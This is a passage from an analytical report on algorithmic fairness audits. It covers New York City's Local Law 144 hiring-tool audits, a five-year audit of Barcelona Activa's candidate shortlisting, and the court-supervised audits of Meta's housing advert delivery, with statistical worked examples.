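75% of the reports used historical data, which is the city's term for records of a tool's actual use. But employers with the same tool may share one audit, as long as each gives the auditor its own records, if it has any. A company that has just bought the tool has none, so it can rely on an audit that includes none of its applicants.

Pooling employers' records is useful because a firm that hires six people a year will never have enough applicants for a reliable ratio, and the combined records of many firms can expose a fault in the tool itself. But a large pool can hide how one employer uses the tool. In a hypothetical case, 49 employers together assess 4,900 men and 4,900 women and select 50% of the men and 48% of the women. A fiftieth employer requires a much higher score on one component of the test, and selects 50 of its 100 men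 but only 20 of its 100 women. Its own impact ratio is 0.40, but it is allowed to post the pooled ratio of 0.95 on its website.

Gerchick and colleagues found that it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rule defines as any data that is not historical. At least 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers could not identify the kind of data in another 9%. In one audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores differed between groups only by chance, regardless of how the real tool treated them. In another, the test data gave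 every group exactly the same selection rate.

Well-designed test data, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, can isolate the effect of the name more cleanly than real applications can. But it cannot show who applies to a particular employer, where that employer sets its cutoff or whether it installed the tool correctly. A yearly audit on test data is in effect a repeated pre-release test. It can catch a bad new version if the auditor runs the data through that version, but it would miss most of the other ways an approved system goes wrong.

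### The second year's audit

The law bars an employer from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, so the first audits should have been repeated by late 2024. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with one from 2024. The other 12 are also cases of null compliance, since the employer or vendor may have skipped the audit, stopped using or selling the tool, or published the new report somewhere obscure.

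Even the 13 pairs are hard to compare. Almost all used the same auditor and the same kind of data both times, which helps, but some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so they could not have shown any change in between. Others added newer data to the old. The reports also lacked a version number or any other indication of whether the vendor had changed the tool, so if a ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a reader cannot tell whether the software or the applicant pool is responsible.

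Earlier reports were often no longer available for comparison. The law requires employers to publish only the most recent audit, and several employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, overwriting it. The city keeps no public collection of the audits. The researchers began saving permanent copies when they noticed reports were being overwritten, but one disappeared before they could save it. Without volunteers saving copies, the public record of a tool would go back one year at most.

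### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Applicants do not always state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many people the calculations leave out for this reason, but does not have to report their results. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several audits more applicants had missing data than complete data.

An invented example shows how much this can matter:

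| | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Women | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| Sex unknown | 100 | 200 | 33% |

The published impact ratio is 0.90 (45%/50%) because the calculation leaves out the last row, the 300 applicants whose sex is unknown. In the worst possible case for women, all 100 of these applicants whom the tool selected were men and all 200 it rejected were women. The tool then selected 600 of 1,100 men (54.5%) and 450 of 1,200 women (37.5%), for a ratio of 0.69. In the opposite case, which is also possible, it selected 500 of 1,200 men (41.7%) and 550 of 1,100 women (50%), so the women's rate is 1.2 times the men's.

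More generally, if the tool selected *w* of *W* women and *m* of *M* men, and the unknown group contains *s* selected and *r* rejected people, the lowest possible value of the women's rate divided by the men's is

[*w* / (*W* + *r*)] ÷ [(*m* + *s*) / (*M* + *s*)]

This limit does not measure how likely the worst case is. In the example, if the 100 selected people were half men and half women, at least 174 of the 200 rejected would have to be women to bring the ratio below 0.8. That would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but it could happen if women who expect discrimination are less likely to state their sex.

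Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. They had only the number of people with missing data, *x*, so for each group in turn they assumed that all *x* belonged to it. If the tool selected *a* of the group's *A* known members, its selection rate must lie between

*a* / (*A* + *x*) and (*a* + *x*) / (*A* + *x*)

They divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged. The resulting lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. That share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that people with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, though they doubt that this is realistic. They acknowledge that putting every unknown applicant in one group is also unrealistic, so the 70% should not be read as an estimate of how many ratios are really below 0.8.

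For very small groups, the limits on the impact ratio are so wide that the published figure means almost nothing. In the city's worked example, where 250 people are of unknown sex or race, the published ratio for the 17 Native American women is 0.79, but by this method it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84.

Auditors could easily publish such limits and the selection rate of the people whose data are missing, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In the example, knowing that rate would barely narrow the range, but an employer should still want to know why only a third of the people who left the question blank were selected, when nearly half of the others were.

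### Three in four test calls went astray

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She added that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue to put education first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

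In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, offered another explanation for the shortage of complaints. The law firm DLA Piper interprets the Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. On one call, staff were told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

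The Comptroller also repeated a check in which the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditor's independence or the data and methods. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

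The department has not confirmed these potential problems. They also come from an unusually cooperative group, because the 32 employers were taken from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither the department's review nor the Comptroller's repeat of it could measure how many other employers should have published an audit.

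Timko and Schmidt give a detailed account of the city's reply, though their employer, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits (including those of the HireVue tools) and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record and route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not study why it receives so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

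The department argued that its resources were limited, which is fair, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is much weaker, because the department relies on complaints to find violations and most of the test complaints got lost. Even if the telephone line worked perfectly, applicants would rarely know that an employer had used a tool without telling them.

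Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has that power and rarely uses it.

### A new commissioner, but the same rule

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, including a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, describes Levine's first ten months as commissioner and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in a newspaper for city workers, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

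That could include Local Law 144, but there is little sign of it so far. The department does not appear to have announced any fines under the law or changes to the rule in 2026. In August its web page mentioned no amendment and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

### The law as a first step

Wright and colleagues are among the law's sharper critics, but they think it has some benefits. To publish an audit, an employer has to find out what its tool does, measure the results, and discuss whether it needs the tool. The law has also created a market for auditors, who are learning how to do the work. And both studies of the law's failings relied on documents that employers would probably never have published voluntarily.

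The benefit for applicants is harder to demonstrate. If employers stop using biased tools, algorithmic bias will fall, but Wright and colleagues point out that overall discrimination in hiring could rise or fall. No one audits the recruiters who replace the software, so an applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a human would be fairer.

Other places have copied parts of the law, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the nation. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains how two states have since taken different approaches. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, although courts may consider an employer's bias testing as evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited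 employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. New York's law sets no such standard, but unlike Illinois's, it requires regular measurements that would show whether an employer meets one.

Several of the fixes researchers propose would cost little. Employers could send every audit to the city, which would publish them all and keep the old ones. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer describes its use. That would remove much of the null compliance, because employers could no longer avoid the law by giving the score slightly less weight.

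A pass mark is more difficult. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, but admit that any number would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would give the audit a consequence, but also give employers another reason to choose flattering data or hide the result. They also discuss a "safe harbour" that would protect employers from liability for what they publish. This would make it less risky for employers to publish honest results, but it could deprive rejected applicants of some of the best evidence they are likely to get. A narrower protection might work better, for example one that lasts a few months and covers only employers that correct the problem and publish a new audit based on their own applicants.

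## Five years of records from Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit published in August, followed candidates through a whole hiring process, whereas New York's audits measure what a hiring tool produces and largely ignore the people who work with it. The Barcelona audit covered the service through which Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds workers for local employers. The agency's staff search TalentClue, a recruitment platform from an outside supplier, and draw up shortlists.

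The audit covers about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so someone the agency considered for ten jobs appears ten times. This was a single retrospective audit, but its yearly figures give some idea of what repeated audits would have found.

### One vacancy, seven stages

Suppose a hotel needs a full-time accounts manager. It sends the agency a job description with the skills, hours and salary (stage 1), and the agency assigns the vacancy to one of its analysts (stage 2). The analyst turns the description into filters and keywords (stage 3) and uses them to search TalentClue (stage 4). The platform returns a list of matching profiles (stage 5), and the analyst draws up a shortlist from it (stage 6). The hotel then interviews candidates and makes its choice (stage 7).

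For each pairing of candidate and vacancy, the agency recorded the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, the job's sector, salary band and contract type, and how far the candidate got, but very little about why. At stage 1, it had no documented procedure for checking whether a vacancy contained discriminatory requirements. At stage 2, it had no way to compare different analysts' decisions. At stage 3, nobody saved the search keywords, so an auditor could not find out whether an analyst had missed most of the older accounts managers by searching for "dynamic" ones.

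The gap at stage 4 is the most worrying. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency did not record who used those filters or when. Searching only for men would, with few exceptions, be direct discrimination, and none of the 497,000 records would show it. The agency also did not record which profiles a search left out (stage 5) or why the analyst rejected people (stage 6). After handing over the shortlist, it did not systematically collect the employer's decision (stage 7).

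An audit of the platform alone would cover stages 4 and 5 at most. The case for covering all seven is partly arithmetic. Say the search returns women at 0.9 times the rate of men, the analyst shortlists the women it returns at 0.9 times the rate of the men, and employers hire from the shortlist in the same proportion. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole does not:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

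Some experimental evidence suggests that this happens with newer technology. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes a *PNAS* study in which the gender biases of large language models accumulated between writing a CV and preselecting candidates.

### What the supplier did not share

TalentClue's maker treats its matching and ranking rules as proprietary. Neither the agency nor the audit team learned whether the platform looks for exact words or similar meanings, how much weight it gives each signal, or whether anyone had ever tested it for fairness. Galdón-Clavell rightly reports this as a finding, because an agency that does not know how its platform ranks people can't check the ranking for discrimination or explain it to a rejected candidate. She does not describe the supplier refusing a request for this information, so the agency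 may never have insisted on it. She recommends that, before buying a platform, agencies make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of the contract.

Even without the supplier's help, the agency could have added pairs of test profiles that differed only in sex or age and checked how its usual searches ranked them. The results might differ today. According to Talent Clue's *Our mission*, the company joined a European group, Beetween, in 2025 and is developing a more "predictive" platform with advanced AI. Records that end in 2022 provide little evidence about that version.

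### Equal at hiring, unequal on the shortlist

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists look quite different:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
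| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For every 1,000 women it considered for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 90. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 119. The impact ratio, which is women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, was below the 0.8 benchmark for full-time and mid-salary jobs, though that benchmark has no legal force in Europe. The gap was wider in some sectors, such as real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46.

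Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast as a case of totals hiding their parts. An invented example shows how that can happen even when women have no advantage anywhere:

| | Men considered | Men shortlisted | Women considered | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time | 800 | 80 (10%) | 640 | 48 (7.5%) | 0.75 |
| Part-time | 200 | 40 (20%) | 360 | 72 (20%) | 1.00 |
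| Total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1.00 |

Analysts shortlist men and women at the same rate for part-time jobs, but shortlist women less often for full-time ones. The overall rates are equal because a larger share of women than men are considered for part-time jobs, where everyone's chances are better. An auditor who calculated only the overall rates would clear the agency.

Barcelona's figures do not quite fit this pattern, because the equal totals are for hiring and the unequal figures by age group are for shortlisting. Women did worse than men at shortlisting in every age group, so a count of shortlisted men and women would probably have shown a gap even without a breakdown by age. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York City requires would have found no discrimination, but the result would depend on which stage the auditor measured.

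The hiring figure is also the shakiest number in the contrast. The agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the recorded hires may be only those that employers happened to report. There cannot have been very many of them, either. The women's share fell by 1.7 percentage points between registration and hiring, and by the usual test a fall of that size becomes significant once the number of hires, *n*, satisfies

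1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) < 0.017

which means above roughly 3,300. So the agency's records contain fewer hires than that. (For comparison, Barcelona Activa's *The Talent Management service promotes connections between companies and professionals in Barcelona* (2025) counts 973 hirings in 2024.) With 2,000 hires, the women's impact ratio at this stage could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.86 and 1.02. "Not significant" here means that the data are too thin to rule out a modest disadvantage.

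Analysts shortlisted women less often than men, yet the hiring figures show women getting nearly their share of the jobs. If those figures are roughly right, employers must have hired shortlisted women somewhat more readily than shortlisted men. The audit does not examine this pattern. Perhaps the analysts had set a higher bar for women, or perhaps employers who hire women are better at reporting back.

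### What else could explain the gap

The records do not include candidates' skills, work experience or qualifications for the job. A comparison of similarly qualified candidates would show a smaller gap if the men considered for full-time posts had more relevant experience, but it could also show a larger one. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, and says that the disparities are evidence of risk, not of cause.

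She also writes that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. A vacancy notice from the audited period makes this doubtful. In Barcelona Activa's *Adjunt/a Direcció Gestió Projecte* (2022), the agency advertised a 40-hour-a-week management job at an ocean sailing foundation and said it would consider only people who applied through a TalentClue link. So at least some candidates chose their vacancies. The agency's current rules also require staff to check that candidates are interested and available before sending their CVs to an employer. If analysts already did this before 2022, some women may have dropped out because of the hours.

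Education may also account for part of the gap. Most groups with higher qualifications were 40% to 42% less likely to be shortlisted than high school graduates, and women made up 58% to 62% of several of those groups. Analysts or employers may have been avoiding overqualified people of both sexes. That would help explain the disparity, but it could still amount to indirect discrimination.

The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary averaged €16,492, against €17,639 for men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. The gap within sectors can't be explained simply by women working in worse-paid industries, but it could reflect differences in hours or seniority. The audit doesn't rule these out because it divides the data by one characteristic at a time, apart from a few combinations such as sex and age.

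With so many comparisons, some will be false alarms. At the usual 5% level, about one test in twenty is significant by chance, so one of the four sectors out of twenty where women's share drops significantly between matching and shortlisting may be due to chance. The salary gap is significant in 12 sectors, far too many for chance to explain. The mid-salary and full-time results also have *p*-values below 0.001, but the tests treat each record as independent when many belong to the same person or vacancy, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Given the size of the dataset, the two main gaps would probably survive a stricter test.

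Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Sex is missing from 24% of the records, which leaves about 378,000 with sex recorded, yet the audit reports more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women. The highest discard rate for any age group is about 13%, yet the rate for men is 35.4%. There may be innocent explanations, such as different definitions or subsets, but a reader would need the underlying counts to tell.

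### Small groups and an absent generation

The audit's most striking disparity concerns candidates recorded as non-binary or other. Analysts shortlisted them 3.51% of the time, compared with 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. The group's total of 285 probably counts records, which could come from far fewer people. If so, ten records led to a shortlisting, whereas the men's rate would have produced 34. A shortfall this large is hard to attribute to chance if the records are independent, but much easier if a handful of people account for most of them. Galdón-Clavell calls the result indicative, which seems right.

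She adds that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to an employer. This sounds damning but proves very little. The agency forwarded only 0.518% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate the chance of seeing no one forwarded in 285 records is

(1 − 0.00518)^285 ≈ 0.23

The agency shortlisted Spanish candidates 10.27% of the time, other EU citizens 5.80% and people from outside the EU 6.48%. These figures need similar care because the audit had no information on language skills or on whether Spain recognised foreign qualifications. The audit also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%. These numbers cannot both be right if they are based on the same count, because one person out of 242 is about 0.4%.

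The dataset contains nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The audit lists this among the disparities that a check of totals would miss. It allows that the agency may have failed to reach older people, that searches or employers may have excluded them, or that someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The last explanation is the most likely, because even a badly prejudiced process would leave a few 58-year-olds among the registered candidates over five years. An exact zero looks more like an age limit in a database query. Barcelona Activa could check this by counting the older people on its register. Until it does, their absence is evidence about the quality of the data but not reliable evidence of how the agency treats older workers.

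The evidence is better for candidates just below that age. Among those aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women. From the youngest group to the oldest, the female-to-male ratios are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77. The gap is largest in the oldest group, but the other groups show no steady trend to support the audit's description of a gap that widens with age.

### From 6.5 points to 1.3

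In 2017 the shortlisting rate for women was about 6.5 percentage points below the rate for men. By 2022 the gap was less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy.

When rates halve, a gap in percentage points will halve too, even if nobody treats women any better. Halving would have brought the gap down to about 3.3 points, but it narrowed by more than that. The impact ratio, which doesn't change when both rates halve, rose from about 0.69 in 2017 to about 0.87 in 2022, assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women. Galdón-Clavell cannot tell whether the agency became fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs changed. The records also run only from September 2017 to September 2022, so seasonal jobs could distort the comparison between the first and last years.

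An auditor who examined the agency only in 2017 would have reported a serious disparity and perhaps called for changes that later proved unnecessary. If the only audit had been in 2022, the auditor would have found a ratio above the four-fifths benchmark and might have raised no concerns, without learning that the agency had shortlisted women far less often than men a few years before.

The trend also affects how to read the audit's main results, because the ratios of 0.758 and 0.786 pool all five years. If the disparity was concentrated in the early years, these ratios describe an agency that had largely changed by 2022, almost four years before the audit came out. Yearly ratios for full-time jobs would show whether the problem had gone away.

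### The argument for continuous evaluation

Galdón-Clavell concludes from the trend that periodic audits are necessary but not enough. She proposes that deployers also evaluate their systems continuously, tracking fairness indicators at each stage and escalating any disparity that exceeds a set threshold. Deployers would be responsible for this evaluation, with support from outside firms. It would reveal problems as they emerged, give the next independent auditor a continuous record, and use data that providers monitoring under the AI Act may not have, such as which candidates were shortlisted.

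Her evidence supports part of this, since it shows that one audit is not enough. But she found the trend by comparing yearly figures, which yearly audits would also have produced. Continuous measurement has a clearer advantage when something changes suddenly, such as when a platform update alters the ranking overnight. Continuous measurement also needs enough data. The agency makes 973 hirings a year, or about 19 a week, and even with equal treatment the women's share of 19 hires would commonly range from a quarter to three-quarters. Shortlistings are more frequent and would give a steadier measure.

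A trial at the Spanish job site InfoJobs illustrates the practical difficulties. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor hiring without letting the employer see candidates' sensitive data. After learning the outcome, a candidate may tell a trusted third party her ethnic group, which is converted to a code, say 3. The software adds a random number, say 5,812, sends 5,815 to the employer and −5,812 to the third party, and deletes the original code and random number. Neither party can work out the code from its number alone, but their computers can jointly calculate each group's results without revealing anyone's code. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

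The trial processed 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes. It was less ambitious than the design because InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only the age and sex that candidates had volunteered. A data scientist took about five months to build the system. The hardest part was interpreting the results. Without an agreed threshold for discrimination, the team could not readily use the system to send automatic alerts. Galdón-Clavell's escalation procedure would face the same problem.

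Auditors may be able to combine periodic and continuous auditing. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a method in which some assessments follow a timetable and others start when the model is updated, the data drifts or performance looks unusual. For Barcelona, that could mean a yearly audit plus an extra one whenever the supplier changes the ranking system.

Galdón-Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas, which sells audits and has a software platform that automates impact analysis and monitoring, according to *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, a profile from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. She therefore has a commercial interest in the recommendation that deployers monitor continuously with help from outside firms. The audit was part of an EU research project, FINDHR, and nothing suggests that she had a stake in how Barcelona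 Activa's figures turned out. Others have reached similar views on monitoring, including a panel of researchers and equality officials, though that panel was also part of FINDHR. Keita (2025) summarises its discussion in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*.

Better records may matter more for the agency than more frequent checks, because neither a yearly audit nor a live dashboard can measure what nobody records. The agency has made some progress in getting records from employers. Barcelona Activa's *Protocol for job offer management*, whose English version dates from about 2024, bars discriminatory vacancies and requires companies to report the outcome of each selection. A company that does not report may be unable to post new vacancies for three months. If employers comply, the next auditor will have proper hiring data.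 But the protocol does not require analysts to save their searches, so the auditor may still be unable to tell whether anyone filtered out women.

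## Meta's advert delivery under court supervision

From January 2023 Meta had to show every four months that it was delivering US housing adverts roughly evenly by sex and race. An outside firm checked the figures, and a federal court could enforce the targets. Unlike New York's audits of hiring tools, these audits had a pass mark.

### How an untargeted advert reaches an uneven audience

Suppose a landlord pays Facebook to advertise a flat to all adults in a city. Each time one of them opens the app, Meta holds an auction among the adverts that could fill the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

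total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the landlord's budget.

Suppose the landlord's bid is 100, the quality score is 1, and Meta's model predicts a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The advert then scores 4 for her and 3 for him. If the best rival advert scores 3.5 for both, only the woman sees the landlord's advert. The same happens with every similar pair, so a difference of one percentage point in predicted interest can produce an audience made up entirely of women, even though the landlord targeted neither sex and may never notice.

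### A settlement without a finding

The US housing department opened the case in 2018, and the Justice Department took it to court on 21 June 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) alleges that Meta breached the Fair Housing Act by letting advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, offering a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and using delivery algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race.

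The parties filed a settlement the same day. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, withdrew the lookalike tool for housing adverts, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta denied all the allegations and the court made no finding on them, although *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the department as having found a violation.

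The parties had not yet decided how well the system had to work. They gave themselves until December 2022 to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the dispute would start again. They needed a short extension but reached agreement in January 2023.

### What the system measures

For each housing advert, the system compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is those who were shown this one. Meta counts impressions, meaning single displays of an advert, and gives heavy users more weight in the eligible audience because they see more adverts. If *e* is a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and *d* is its share of this advert's impressions, the variance is

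½ × the sum of |*e* − *d*| over all groups

This is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the two distributions match. (It is not the variance of ordinary statistics.) An invented example for race:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible audience | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| This advert | 68% | 9% | 13% | 10% |

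The differences are 8, 6, 2 and 0 points, so the variance is 8%.

When the variance grows, the system applies a multiplier to raise or lower the bid for particular users. In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.3 would raise the flat's value for the man from 3 to 3.6, enough to beat the rival advert. The part of the system that chooses the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, but not the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that if this works, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly. That seems right, since the adjustment can narrow a gap between groups only if the summary is a good enough proxy for group membership.

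### Estimating race from a surname and a ZIP code

Meta knows the sex that users state in their profiles, but it does not record their race. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two facts from the census: how common each race is among people with a given surname, and where people of each race live. For each race,

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

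For example, a user might have a surname whose bearers are 50% white, 45% Black and 5% other, and live in a ZIP code that is home to 2 in every 100,000 white Americans, 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 100,000 others. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its ZIP code figure gives 1.0, 4.5 and 0.2, so the chance that the user is Black is 4.5/5.7, or 79%. Meta assigns a race when its probability passes 50%, so it would count this user as Black, and it would be wrong about roughly one in five such users.

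Such errors tend to hide disparities. If two groups are the same size and an advert's impressions split 40% to 60% between them, the variance is 10%. If Meta misclassifies one in five members of each group as belonging to the other, the measured split is 44% to 56%, and the variance appears to be 6%.

The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, did not check the estimates against people's actual race, so the error rate among Meta's users is unknown. It tested how much the 50% threshold matters by using invented people with realistic surnames and ZIP codes. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that 96% of the invented adverts had a variance of 10% or less with a threshold of 50%, but only 59.5% did with a threshold of 60%. Guidehouse accepted 50% because researchers and the finance industry commonly use thresholds from 50% to 60%. That is a fair defence of Meta's choice, but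 it supports a 60% threshold equally well, and using that could have changed the results a great deal.

To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to the counts for each racial group, a technique called differential privacy. It also makes no estimate when fewer than ten people are in an advert's audience on a given day. The noise can be large for a single advert. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times, one advert's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, though, noise makes delivery look less equal than it is, so it is more likely to make Meta miss a target than meet one. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) identifies two exceptions, one involving adverts with few impressions, and concludes that neither affected the verdict.

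### Targets and results

The targets do not limit the variance of every advert. They set the share of adverts that must stay within 10%, and within 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave the court the full list in a joint letter with Meta. The targets rose in April, August and December 2023 and then stayed the same. These are the first and last targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, with the results that Guidehouse verified:

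| Share of adverts with | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance by sex up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

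Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all adverts with at least 300 impressions. Each report came out about two months after the period ended, whereas the last review of the federal prison score came out almost two years after its follow-up ended.

Meta supplied a table of impressions for each advert, already added up by group. Guidehouse applied the same formula as Meta to this table, and its figures matched Meta's to the decimal place. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts themselves. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process, which is better evidence that the method works as described. It did not buy adverts of its own to see who received them.

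Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of adverts, each for a day and $20, with the system on for one copy and off for the other. They switched it on by labelling adverts for things like golf and hair products as housing adverts. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people reached, so they used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences of Black people in some regions and white people in others. The region where an advert appeared then indicated the viewer's likely race.

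In all 18 comparisons, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The comparison is somewhat circular, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the adverts run with the system on. But a baseline calculated from the sizes of the audiences that Meta matched to real accounts was almost the same, so the main result is probably sound.

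### What the court could do

If Meta missed its targets in one period, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. If it missed them in two consecutive periods, either side could start the dispute procedure, and after at least 60 days of talks the court could impose any remedy the law allows. Sanctions would have taken about a year from the start of the first missed period. That is slow, but no other case so far has had a set procedure for bringing a missed target before a judge. The law on the federal prison score, for instance, sets no maximum disparity.

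Agreeing on the measure in advance also prevented Meta from choosing a more favourable one later. The reviewer, Guidehouse, was less independent, because Meta proposed it and paid it. However, the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the settlement barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the matter. Guidehouse could ask for any information it considered necessary to check whether Meta had met the targets, and the court would settle disputes about access.

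There is no sign that the court ever had to step in. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, showed no court filings between January 2023 and early November 2025. The latest published results appear to be those for May to August 2024, the fifth set listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's page about the case as of January 2025. Five more reporting periods passed before the supervision ended.

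Supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta's obligations and the court's jurisdiction lasted only as long as the agreement, so unless the parties extended it, Meta has since been free to change the system or turn it off. It is unclear whether Meta has done either. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but if delivery became uneven again, the department would probably have to bring a new case, without an agreed measure or a reviewer already receiving the data.

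### Which adverts and groups the targets covered

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The targets covered only sex and four estimated racial or ethnic categories. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that they also didn't cover combinations of these characteristics, so an advert could fail to reach Black women and still meet the targets for both sex and race.

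In July 2023, after the first report, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the verification had succeeded. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it had no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues ran their hair product advert under the housing label, Black users received 43% to 44% of the impressions. They received 55% to 60% under the jobs and credit labels, and 60% to 65% with no label. The test covered one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less for job and credit adverts, where nobody was checking the results.

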